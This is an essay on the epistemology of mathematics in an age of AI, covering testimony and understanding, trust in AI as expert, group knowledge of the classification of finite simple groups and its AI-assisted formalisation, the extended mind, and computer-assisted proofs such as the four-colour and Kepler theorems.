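Linda Zagzebski argues in *On Epistemology* that nobody can give another person understanding directly. A good teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which understanding arose and hope that the student acquires it too. Alison Hills, writing about moral testimony in 2009, gave a reason, which is that understanding why something is true involves abilities that a person does not gain by believing someone. The person must be able to follow an explanation, give it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases where the reasons are a little different.

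A child who is told that each odd number forms an L-shaped layer of a square can believe and repeat this, and so in a sense knows why adding the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, always gives a square. But until the child sees the layers, the explanation won't help them add up the even numbers.

Kenneth Boyd replied in *Testifying Understanding* (2017) that this is true only of hard cases. Some things are easy to understand, either for everyone or for a particular listener. Someone who hears that a house burned down because of faulty wiring immediately understands why. A listener with the right background can take in much harder material almost as quickly, as the topologists at Thurston's workshop did.

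Federica Malfatti argues that people can gain understanding from a speaker who lacks it. This can happen when the speaker passes on a theory or another representation that the listeners can work with. For example, a teacher who has never fully understood a proof may present it accurately enough for a gifted student to understand it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Zagzebski allows that teaching can produce understanding, and Boyd's easy cases are easy because the listener already has most of the abilities that Hills requires. For frontier results, which are hard by definition, Boyd's argument applies only to specialists in the same area. Everyone else can gain the knowledge immediately but must work to gain the understanding, if they can gain it at all. Malfatti's claim matters more for machines, because if she is right, people could come to understand a proof from an AI system's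 explanation even if the system itself understands nothing.

### Whether the chain must end in someone who grasps the matter

Jennifer Lackey has questioned the assumption that speakers must believe what they pass on. In one of her cases, a creationist schoolteacher named Stella considers it her duty to teach evolution, and does so accurately from reliable sources. Her pupils come to know facts about human evolution that Stella does not know, because she does not believe them. This case does not yet refute Hardwig, because Stella's sources lead back to biologists who have the evidence.

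Another of Lackey's cases is more damaging. Brain lesions cause a woman named Bertha to consistently misidentify animals and consistently lie about them, so that when she sees a deer, she thinks it is a horse but says it was a deer. Lackey holds that a hearer with no reason for doubt can learn from Bertha that there was a deer, even though Bertha believes it was a horse. On this view, what matters is whether a speaker's statements are reliable.

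If Lackey is right, a chain of trust can provide knowledge even when it ends in a source that understands nothing, so people can learn theorems from an AI system without first settling whether it has beliefs. Some philosophers would object that Bertha's hearers are using her as an instrument, like a thermometer, and that someone must have good grounds for trusting an instrument. But those grounds can be evidence that the instrument is reliable, which doesn't require an understanding of deer.

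Human understanding requires more. Stella's pupils may come to understand evolution because she gives them the explanation along with the facts, whereas Bertha's hearers learn only that there was a deer. A machine can be like either of them, since some machine results have come as bare equations and others with ideas that people went on to use. So the original source doesn't have to be a person who understands the result, but people will understand it only if someone who hears it works out why it is true.

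### When the last link is a machine

Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their competence, such as credentials, signs of vested interest or bias, and their track records. Some of these work better than others when the expert is an AI system.

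Of the ways to judge an expert, checking their track record carries over best to AI systems. Goldman pointed out that a novice who can't follow an astronomer's reasoning can still check whether a predicted eclipse happens. Testers can give an AI system thousands of questions with known answers, far more than any human expert would agree to answer. But a new version of a model may behave differently from the version that was tested. A good record on settled questions is also weaker evidence of reliability at the frontier, just as referees stop trusting an author's reputation when the author changes fields.

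Agreement between machines is weaker evidence than agreement between people with different training. Goldman noted that if a guru's followers would repeat whatever the guru said, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. Copies of one model may be in a similar position, because they are likely to share blind spots. Andersen and colleagues see a benefit in having several experts check a proof, but that benefit depends on the experts checking it in different ways.

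An AI system can answer questions at any hour and at any length. This is an advantage for someone with Katz's training, because he could tell a good answer from a bad one, and a mathematical argument is no worse for having come from a machine. Goldman thought that novices could learn something from seeing which expert dealt better with objections, but that evidence is weaker when the speaker can produce a fluent reply to anything. Experts may also have to relearn which passages to suspect. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees takes a sudden change in the level of detail as a sign that the author is unsure of something. That is a habit of human authors, and machines may make mistakes in passages that read smoothly.

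Signs of bias are also harder to interpret in a model than in a human expert, because people know a good deal about why experts lie or cut corners and much less about what might lead a model to mislead them. The problem is more serious given Hardwig's contrast between laypeople and fellow experts, who can detect a biased source by testing its reasoning. If no person can follow a model's argument, specialists become laypeople with respect to it and lose that ability.

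Accountability carries over least to AI systems. All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees agreed that the author bears the main responsibility for a paper's correctness, and mathematicians who publish serious mistakes can damage their reputations. An AI system has no career to lose, so a person or company has to answer for what it produces. Alpöge could answer for releasing the Riemann proof, but he could not have defended its argument as Wiles defended his. *An Ecology of Epistemic Authority* (2011) contrasts trust among scientists with knowledge that an unaccountable institution imposes from above, and argues that Hardwig's account is a poorer model for democratic life than many philosophers have assumed. People who take an AI system's word are partly trusting the company that trained and tested it, and they have better grounds for that trust if outsiders can examine the training and testing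 and the company has to respond to their findings.

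## When a group understands what no member does

The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in mathematics, is a test case for Hardwig's idea that a community can know what no member knows. Its proof took several decades, and none of the hundred or so mathematicians who wrote it has read all of it.

### The enormous theorem

A group is a collection of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the collection, and every operation has one that undoes it. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of a cube, which has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, which don't break down any further. The cube's rotations break down into simple groups with 2, 2, 2 and 3 elements, much as 24 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3. But the 60 rotations of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces,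 form a simple group, even though 60 is not a prime number.

The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups. All but 26 belong to one of 18 infinite families. One family consists of the cyclic groups of prime order, which are like the rotations of a polygon with a prime number of sides. Another consists of the alternating groups, each made up of half the ways to rearrange five or more objects. The other 16 are families of "groups of Lie type", which mathematicians build mostly from grids of numbers. The 26 exceptions are called sporadic groups. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

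Much of the difficulty was in proving that the list was complete. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson showed, in 255 pages, that every simple group outside the cyclic family has an even number of elements. Any such group must contain an operation that undoes itself when repeated, as a half-turn does. Mathematicians could then investigate an unknown simple group by studying the operations that commute with that one, meaning those that give the same result whether done before or after it.

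In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, the philosophers Habgood-Coote and Tanswell draw on research by the historian Alma Steingart to describe how the community worked. It had no central management. Daniel Gorenstein, who proposed a 16-step plan in 1971, was the closest it had to a manager. Members exchanged unpublished papers and graduate students, and outsiders found it hard to contribute. Even insiders could not always follow one another. Paul Fong, reviewing a 260-page paper by Gorenstein and two others, admitted that he had not read or followed all the details. In such cases, Steingart argues, the community relied on the authors' reputations.

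In a 1982 book, Gorenstein dated the proof's completion to February 1981. Many of the results were still preprints, and the proof had gaps. The largest concerned the "quasithin" groups, a hard special case that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled only in 2004, in a work of 1,221 pages. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions another omitted case, which Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon repaired later. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

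By the early 1980s, group theorists had also begun a second-generation proof, partly so that the argument would not be lost when the people who knew it died. Gorenstein, Solomon and Richard Lyons wanted to remove errors, revise early papers using later ideas and show how the parts connect. They expected the proof to fill eleven volumes and 3,000 to 4,000 pages. Eight volumes had appeared by 2018, some long after Gorenstein's death, and the work was still under way in August 2026.

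### A forty-year-old mistake

Nie and Zhang's team, based mainly at Tsinghua University, spent about seven months of 2026 using AI agents to turn part of the original proof into more than 994,000 lines of Lean code. In September, team member Zhou Yuan said that a complete formalisation was still a very long way off (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). Less than eight weeks later, the company Axiom Math released a complete formalisation. Its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines, building partly on the Tsinghua code.

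The agents followed the original proof and found 34 places where the published record needed more than a trivial correction. The most serious concerned John Walter's 1986 argument for the unbalanced group theorem, which helps mathematicians identify a whole group from part of its internal structure. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) explains that Walter assumed that a certain procedure, applied to groups in a particular family, yields only simple groups in the same family. The agents found an exception in which the procedure starts from a simple group of 58,800 elements and yields one of 168 elements, which is outside that family.

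Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was right but its proof was flawed. Axiom's team consulted Lyons and Solomon, and a theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976 suggested a way round the problem. The agents then constructed and proved a new theorem to fill the gap in the proof. After the formalisation was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that used methods from the original proof and did not need the new theorem.

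### Who knew that the list was complete?

For decades, mathematicians had relied on a theorem whose published proof contained a false step. Whether they knew the theorem depends partly on what counts as knowing it. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish knowing that a theorem is correct from knowing its proof. A person can learn from someone else that a theorem is correct. Knowing its proof means understanding the proof's shape and key steps and being able to carry out most of them. A person can also know a theorem by working through a proof of it. Any mathematician could have learned from experts that the list was complete, but nobody had worked through the whole argument.

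Philosophers have proposed that a proof must let a reader take it in as a whole, convince an expert without appeal to authority, and show which step failed if someone found a counterexample to the theorem. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell point out that each condition concerns what one person could do. No one person could do these things with the classification's 15,000 pages. Either the classification had no proof, or a community can meet the conditions together. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that any good account of the theorem's standing has to be social.

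On the simplest social account of knowledge, a group knows whatever all or most of its members know. Nearly all group theorists believed that the list was complete, so on this account the community can count as knowing that it was. But each expert knew a few of the proof's 500 articles, and hardly any article was familiar to most of the experts, so the account also implies that the community knew almost none of its own proof.

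As Kallestrup (2025) notes, Margaret Gilbert's examples are meant to show that a group may not believe something even when all its members do. Suppose a college's library committee and its food committee have the same members, all of whom privately think the library is too small. The library committee may have adopted that view while the food committee has never discussed it. For Gilbert, a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. Group theorists came close to such a commitment at conferences in Durham in 1978 and Santa Cruz in 1979, where they seem to have reached a consensus that the project was nearly finished. But their agreement could not settle the quasithin case, which was still open when Gorenstein made his announcement.

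Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) begins with a problem about voting. Suppose three experts judge a proof that works only if two lemmas are both right.

| | Lemma A is right | Lemma B is right | The proof works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts both lemmas and rejects what follows from them. To be consistent, the panel can vote on the lemmas alone and accept the proof, even though two of its three members think the proof fails. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgment can differ from its members' judgments, and that a group that manages its judgments well enough can count as an agent in its own right.

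Group theorists were in a similar position. They accepted each part of the classification because they trusted the people who had checked it, and they accepted the whole because the parts implied it. Any one of them might still have bet that at least one of the 500 articles contained a serious mistake. List and Pettit explain how a community can hold a position that few of its members would have reached by adding up their own doubts. However, the group theorists never voted or used any other procedure to combine their judgments. Gorenstein's plan gave the later stages some structure, but they coordinated mostly by talking to one another.

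In Alexander Bird's account, a group can know something without a vote or a joint commitment. His paper *Social Knowing* (2010) imagines a scientist, Dr N, who publishes a discovery in a little-read journal and dies. Everyone who read the paper also dies or forgets it. Years later, another researcher finds it through an index and uses it. Bird thinks the discovery remained part of scientific knowledge even while nobody had it in mind. In his view, science knows things in something like the way a person does. It produces statements, has ways of making them likely to be true, such as peer review, and uses them in further research and in action. He argues that such a group is held together by the division of labour, an idea he takes from the sociologist Émile Durkheim. His main example is the community of semiconductor physicists, as Pharr explains in *Are Philosophers Functionally Integrated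 Enough to Socially Know?* (2025).

Bird's account fits the size of the classification well, because it does not require anyone to hold all 15,000 pages in mind. It fits the contents of those pages less well. Anyone who had looked up Walter's argument would have found a false step. The pages also left out know-how that experts passed on in person, and some of the results Gorenstein relied on in 1981 had not been published.

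Jennifer Lackey objects more generally that knowledge should make a difference to what the knower does. While Dr N's discovery was forgotten, any scientist asked about it would have said that nobody knew. Defenders of group knowledge reply that groups act differently from individuals, often through devices such as indexes and databases. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* defends a middle position, that some group knowledge does not reduce to what members know but still depends entirely on facts about them. If so, a record that no member has in mind is not enough to give the group knowledge.

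Group theorists were confident in the classification of finite simple groups even though they knew that the literature was full of mistakes. Gorenstein's reasons were that most errors were "local", meaning that an expert could fix them on the spot, and that so many people had approached the problem from different directions that they could hardly have overlooked a whole group. Feit predicted in 1983 that any errors would yield to methods already developed for the classification and would not lead to new simple groups. Thompson was less sure that experts would notice an omission. When a colleague asked him to imagine that he had died and that St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found the one group they had missed, Thompson said he would have no chance.

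The formalisation has largely borne out Feit's prediction. It confirmed the list, and methods from the original proof were enough to get past the mistake in Walter's argument. This suggests that the community's knowledge lay less in the exact wording of its articles than in its ability to repair them. If nobody can know a theorem on the basis of an incorrect proof, then nobody knew this one until October 2026. But by that standard a good deal of accepted mathematics was never known either, since mathematicians often repair published proofs. It is more worrying that mathematicians could have repaired Walter's argument but didn't for forty years, because no person had noticed the mistake.

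### From knowing to understanding

A group can also know that its list is complete without understanding why. Hadari and Koberda allow that a community can develop and sustain understanding collectively, but philosophers disagree about what that would take. In *Group Understanding*, Kenneth Boyd contrasts a deflationary account, on which a group understands something when most or all of its members do, with an inflationary one, on which the group's understanding does not depend only on theirs. Deflationists would have to say that group theorists never understood the proof of the classification. Inflationists can say that group theorists did understand it, but they must explain how a group can grasp anything.

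William James illustrated the difficulty in 1890 by imagining twelve people in a row, each thinking as hard as they can about one word of a twelve-word sentence. None of them is thinking of the sentence. This objection seems especially strong against group understanding, because understanding consists largely in seeing connections. If one person understands the quasithin case and another understands the unbalanced group theorem, their two states of mind don't add up to an understanding of how those results fit together. On this view, only a mind can understand something, and "the community understands" is shorthand for "various people understand various parts".

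Sven Delarivière defends collective understanding by starting from abilities, as Avigad does. If understanding consists in what someone can do, we can also ask what a group can do when its members work together. Delarivière compares a group that most people would readily say has understanding to one that they wouldn't, and asks which differences matter. James's twelve people are an extreme example of the second kind of group, because they don't communicate. If they could talk, they could put the sentence together, discuss what it meant and answer questions about it.

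Suppose someone had asked group theorists in 2005 why there is no 27th sporadic group. Solomon or Lyons could have explained how the proof divides all possible groups into cases and why every case leads back to the list. For the quasithin case, they could have sent the person to Aschbacher or Smith, who could have defended their argument in detail. The community could answer further questions in the same way, and it could extend its work, as Harada and Solomon did when they filled in the omitted case. This looks like understanding, though no one person could have supplied all of it.

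The example also partly supports James. The questioner got an answer because each person consulted understood a part, and because a few understood the outline well enough to know whom to ask. Gorenstein's estimates of the proof's length ran from 5,000 to 10,000 pages, and Habgood-Coote and Tanswell report that very few people could claim even to know how the whole proof fits together. Without those few, the remaining specialists could still have explained their own parts but would have had trouble explaining why those parts were enough. A group can therefore understand more than any member, but only if members understand the parts and someone, or some sequence of conversations, connects them.

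### Progress for whom

On Bird's view, science progresses when it accumulates knowledge. By that measure, the second-generation proof, a forty-year rewriting of a proof that everyone already accepts, adds little except security to a theorem that mathematicians already relied on. Finnur Dellsén argued in 2016 that progress is instead an increase in understanding. One of his examples is Albert Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Dellsén thinks the explanation was progress even before anyone had enough evidence to know that it was right. On his view, scientists could also accumulate knowledge of meaningless correlations without making any progress.

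Dellsén has since changed his view of whose understanding counts. In *Scientific progress: By-whom or for-whom?* (2023), he argues that progress should be measured by what it offers the people researchers work for, including other scientists, doctors, policymakers and the public, rather than by changes in the researchers' own minds. Science progresses when it makes information available that enables these people to understand more, even if nobody's understanding improves immediately. On this account the second-generation proof is clearly progress, because a student who wants to know why the list is complete will be able to find out from eleven volumes instead of 500 articles.

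A correct proof that is publicly available but unreadable is a harder case. The Riemann proof was like this when the checks on it finished. Bird could say that science then knew the hypothesis to be true, much as it knew Dr N's result. But the first competent person to find Dr N's unread paper could understand it, whereas people who downloaded the Riemann proof's 17 million lines of code could not understand the proof by reading it.

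On Dellsén's account, releasing such a proof was progress because it put people in a position to understand more about prime numbers. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop the condition. But the code helps people understand why the hypothesis is true only so far as they can get an explanation out of it, which is probably a matter of degree. People with a checked proof and an AI system to question have a better chance of finding the explanation than people with neither, but a worse one than the readers of a good textbook. On this reading, much of the progress would come later from the guide, once someone wrote it.

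Dellsén's account also needs to specify who the "relevant people" are. If only specialists count, a guide that a dozen of them could follow would be enough for progress. If the public counts, few results in pure mathematics have been much progress. The account is most plausible when the audience varies with the result, so that a proof in number theory has to reach number theorists and a finding about vaccines has to reach doctors and patients.

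### When some members are machines

Axiom's project was the work of a group of people and AI agents. The agents broke the proof into tasks, wrote the code and found the mistake in Walter's argument. People planned the work, got it moving again when it stalled, and supplied Solomon's idea through his writings and probably through conversation. If groups can understand things, a group like this seems a good candidate.

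The best argument that a mixed group of people and AI agents understands the classification is that theories of group understanding don't depend on what the members are made of. Delarivière looks at what the group can do, and Bird looks at how its parts work together. A mixed group may do better on both counts than the group theorists of 2005 did. Its members can find a false step that people missed for forty years, and an agent can explain a lemma after its author has died. Each group theorist already depended on colleagues for nearly all of the proof, so anyone who doesn't count a machine's contribution needs to explain why a colleague's counted. The material was also largely human, since the agents worked from articles that people had written. On this view, the mixed group's understanding is a continuation of ours.

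The best reply is that a group's ability may not belong to the people in it. A traveller with an interpreter can hold a conversation in Japanese, and the pair speaks Japanese even though the traveller doesn't. If every traveller from a country relied on foreign interpreters, nobody would say that the country's people had learned the language. Similarly, a group of humans and machines could explain and extend a theorem while the machines did all of that work. The humans could then ask the group questions, but they could not judge the answers. They would have less epistemic agency than the group theorists of 2005, who could each test at least part of what their colleagues told them.

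Ronald Giere thought that the people and machines in a large experiment could produce knowledge as one system, but that only the people had that knowledge. In *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, Uygun Tunç (2023) contrasts this view with accounts that treat a scientific collaboration as a knower, such as Karin Knorr-Cetina's. If Giere is right, asking whether a mixed group understands distracts from the important question of what its human members have learned.

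The two sides are partly answering different questions. A mixed group may well understand something in Delarivière's sense. Whether this is human understanding depends on what the people in the group could still explain, use and extend together without the machines. For the classification, they could do about as much as before, or slightly more, because the experts on the original proof would still have their knowledge and Axiom has published a 35-page paper on the repaired theorem. For the Riemann proof as it stood when the checks finished, they could have done very little, since even Alpöge had not mastered the mathematics around it. So a group can have human understanding of something that no member fully understands, as group theorists did, but only if people understand the parts and the connections between them.

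This test may be too strict. Many mathematicians could not explain their own results without notes, and some could not without a computer, yet nobody attributes the understanding to the notes. But a mathematician can usually rewrite lost notes, while the traveller cannot carry on the conversation without the interpreter.

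## Instruments and computers as parts of the knower

Some philosophers think that a mathematician's notes can be part of the mathematician's mind, although nobody thinks the notes themselves understand anything. If these philosophers are right, human knowledge has depended on nonhuman things since people began writing, and AI systems may be only a recent addition. Mathematicians also have fifty years' experience with proofs that rely on calculations nobody could do by hand.

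### Otto's notebook

In the video game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The extended mind* (1998) that turning the shape on the screen for this purpose is as much a part of thinking as turning it mentally. They argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside someone's head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

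Clark and Chalmers extend the principle to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, so Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook. A twin of Otto's with an identical brain who had written "51st Street" in his notebook would have a different belief.

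Not every notebook is part of someone's mind. Otto's has four features that support the claim:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted each entry at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail on several counts, except for people unusually reliant on it and unusually trusting. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the idea, Clark writes that mobile access to Google fails because people don't automatically accept what they find.

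Terry Dartnall objected that a chip in his head containing a treatise on nuclear physics would not make him know nuclear physics. The treatise might even be in a language he couldn't read. Clark replies that a notebook counts only in combination with everything else Otto does with the information, and that people who learn a Latin text by rote without understanding it still have knowledge of a sort. This defends Otto's belief about an address well, because using an address takes little understanding, but it helps much less with a proof. Someone with all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof on a chip could recite any of them and still be unable to explain why the hypothesis is true.

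### Finding a ship's position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied larger systems of people and tools. His 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild* describes how the crew of a US Navy ship works out its position near land. Giere builds on this case in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*.

Suppose a tower stands on the coast two miles due west of a lighthouse. A sailor on one side of a ship finds the lighthouse in a telescopic sight and reports by telephone that it lies exactly north-east. A sailor on the other side reports that the tower lies exactly north-west. In the pilothouse, the navigator draws a line on a chart south-west from the lighthouse and another south-east from the tower. The ship is where the lines cross, one mile south of the point halfway between the two landmarks.

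Neither sailor knows the ship's position, and the navigator has not taken either sighting. Nobody has done any trigonometry, because drawing the lines on the chart makes it unnecessary. Hutchins calls this distributed cognition, meaning that the thinking is spread across people, instruments and the chart. It also depends on naval rank, because the navigator has to be able to give the sailors orders.

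Giere finds the same thing in ordinary arithmetic. Few people can multiply 456 by 789 in their heads, but anyone who knows the multiplication tables can do it on paper, so the system that multiplies is the person together with the paper. He also watched physicists at Indiana University's cyclotron, a particle accelerator, in the 1980s. He came to think that the accelerator, detectors, computers and people were gathering the data together, so it was a mistake to ask who was gathering it.

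Giere counts something as part of such a system if it affects which result comes out, but not if it only makes it possible to get any result at all. This is his answer to the worry that the system has no boundary. The cyclotron ran on electricity from coal mined in the western United States, but the miners were surely not doing nuclear physics. By Giere's criterion, a technician who keeps the beam steady belongs to the system, but the mine does not.

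By this test, an AI that finds a proof is obviously part of the system that produced the proof. But Giere thought that only the people in such a system have knowledge, and he would keep the word "mind" for creatures with brains. He prefers the impersonal wording "it has been scientifically established that". Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, objects that this account still models the group on an individual thinker. Even so, Giere's caution is useful here. He gives good reasons to think that tools are part of the network that produces knowledge, as the continuity argument requires, but this doesn't show that people learn what the network produces. A captain whose navigator never reported the ship's position would not know it, however well the rest of the system had worked.

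### Generative AI as part of a mind

In a 2025 article, which *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises, Clark applies his idea to generative AI and argues that AI systems can in principle function as parts of a person's thinking. He adds that people will need "extended cognitive hygiene", or critical habits that make sure handing over some of their thinking improves their own thinking instead of degrading it.

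*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) replies that language models fail the original test. Otto doesn't check facts in his notebook, but people should check what a language model tells them, so a model used well is "consulted, not extended". The objection also reveals a tension in Clark's position, because the more hygienic people are, the less automatically they accept an AI system's output, and the less it resembles Otto's notebook. A careless user comes closer to having an extended mind, but carelessness is not a good way to use a model.

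Clark could answer that automatic trust was only a rough condition, or that people can learn to trust an AI system for some tasks and not for others. *Doom Researching* makes a similar distinction between tasks. Researchers who use AI to convert a unit or find a reference still make the intellectual judgments themselves, but not if they let it decide which questions matter and what to conclude.

A language model also differs from a notebook in who controls what it contains. Kim Sterelny argued that even notebooks and charts are not part of the mind, because other people can tamper with them, and people have to guard against deception in a way they don't with signals inside their own bodies. Clark accepts that people are vulnerable to this but doubts that they are so guarded about everything they perceive. Tampering is a remote worry for Otto, who wrote his notebook himself, but users of a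 language model rely on something written by a company that can change it. José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold therefore use a weaker term, "AI extenders", which can apply to tools that people don't automatically trust. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers this term, partly because it draws attention to the risks that people will lose the ability they have extended, become dependent, or be manipulated.

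When people and AI work together, it isn't obvious which extends the other. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot that answers questions by searching 58 of Clark's publications. In *ChatGPT, extended*, they asked whether the chatbot was itself an extended system and decided it was not. But the question is also fair to ask about a project like Axiom Math's, in which AI agents worked from articles by human group theorists and used that literature somewhat like a notebook.

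### The four-colour theorem

The best-known computer-assisted proof is Appel and Haken's 1976 proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours.

Appel and Haken began by supposing that the four-colour theorem was false. There would then be a counterexample with the fewest possible countries, and every smaller map would need only four colours. They drew up a list of 1,834 arrangements of countries and argued that any smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them. They then used a computer, which ran for over a month, to show that a map containing any of these arrangements can be reduced to a smaller map, and that a four-colouring of the smaller map leads to a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map has a four-colouring, so the supposed counterexample has one too, which is a contradiction.

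Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, connects the case with Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a proof must be surveyable, which means that people must be able to recognise and reproduce it, even if it is long or difficult. Anyone with a computer could run Appel and Haken's cases again, but nobody could go through them all the way people read a proof. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the proof, gave up, and found a simpler one that still needed a computer. The part of the original proof that people were meant to check by hand was not easy to survey either, and as far as the four knew, nobody had independently checked all of it.

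In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem had made mathematics partly empirical. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) reconstructs his argument as saying that anyone who believes the theorem has to assume that carefully written programs reliably give true answers. This is a claim about a piece of equipment, like the claim that a thermometer is accurate, and pure reasoning can't establish it. So people know the theorem, but partly by experiment. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed in 1980, but in an early form of the continuity argument, they thought that mathematics had always been empirical in some sense and that the proof was therefore not philosophically new.

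Tyler Burge disagreed with all three in 1998. He compared relying on a computer to relying on memory. A mathematician may use a lemma in a proof because she remembers proving it that morning. She doesn't test her memory first or mention it in her paper, because her reason for accepting the lemma is the argument she remembers, not a fact about her brain. Burge held that people are entitled to trust memory this way unless they have reason to doubt it. He thought they are similarly entitled to accept what other minds intelligibly present as true, and he extended this second entitlement to Appel and Haken's computer.

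On this view, the computer was doing Appel and Haken's reasoning for them, much faster than they could. They knew exactly how it handled each case and could have handled any single case the same way themselves. They had to test the machine first, but only to establish that it could carry out their reasoning. They believed the theorem because of the reasoning itself. If they had learned that the machine was malfunctioning, they would have lost their justification, just as a person would if she learned that her memory was failing.

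Burge's account has the advantage of treating long human proofs and computer proofs alike. If using a computer makes a proof empirical, then relying on memory or notes should too, and hardly any proof would be purely mathematical. But Burge limited his account with the example of an imagined mathematical genius whose explanations are so opaque that nobody understands the reasoning. People could trust the genius because of a good record, but they would not have the kind of justification that Appel and Haken had. So although Burge is willing to count a computer as something like another mind, he still thinks it matters whether people can understand what that mind is doing.

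### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no way of packing equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, after working on it with his student Samuel Ferguson. They reduced the problem to several thousand arrangements of balls around a central one, and used a computer to solve about 100,000 optimisation problems to show that none was better than Kepler's. The proof had some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

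The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify it. They could follow the argument and test it for consistency in many places, but they could not check all of the computer's calculations, and they had run out of energy. Fejes Tóth compared the panel to referees in experimental science, who can look for inconsistencies in a paper but can't certify that the experiment came out as described. He expected mathematicians to have to get used to this. The philosopher Tymoczko had already compared such proofs to experiments, but Fejes Tóth did so after years of trying to referee one.

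Hales responded by producing a formal proof, which he and 21 colleagues completed in 2014 with two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. Readers of the formal proof can rely on proof assistants that many people use for many purposes, instead of having to trust programs that Hales and Ferguson had written for this one problem. Checking one group of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Georges Gonthier had already produced a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005.

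The formal proof removed the doubt that the referees could not, but the ideas already existed. Hales understood why the problem reduces to a finite number of arrangements, and he rewrote the argument in detail so that his colleagues could formalise it. People planned the proof and chose the steps that the machines carried out and checked.

### Two kinds of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether its results are right. A process can be opaque to one person and not to another. Humphreys also recognises a stronger kind of opacity, in which human limitations make it impossible for anyone to know all of this.

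People can fail to follow a computation for different reasons. Moradifam (2026) notes in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the four-colour proof had too many steps to verify by hand, though each was transparent in principle. Duede and Davey explain that Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which arrangement the computer was considering and what it was doing with it, because they knew the rules and could see how the code carried them out.

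A trained neural network is opaque in another way. People understand how to train one, and students write the training algorithms in introductory courses. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, to reduce the network's errors. Anyone with access to the finished network can look up every weight, but people generally can't say what rule it follows when it turns a question into an answer. Reading faster would help someone with the four-colour proof but not with a network, because a network has no list of known rules to read.

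### When an opaque system can give knowledge

To see whether this difference matters, Duede and Davey imagine a network trained to recognise which graphs, or diagrams of points and lines, can be coloured with four colours. It has never made a mistake in tests. In about a minute, it reports that all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's graphs can be coloured. (Duede and Davey describe the original computer's task in the same way, which is a simplification.) They think the network's record would make this report strong evidence for the theorem. It would not be mathematical knowledge, because nobody would know what reasoning, if any, the network had done.

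Even 1,834 correct answers in a row could be weaker evidence than they sound. If the network were right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would still have about a 16% chance of such a run. A proof with many cases needs an error rate far lower than most tests could establish.

People can still learn mathematics from an opaque system if it gives them something to check. Duede and Davey's real example is a system built around a language model, which searched for large "cap sets". These are sets of points, with coordinates taken from 0, 1 and 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and the system found one with 512. Nobody could follow how the model had arrived at it, but mathematicians knew it was a cap set because they could verify it themselves.

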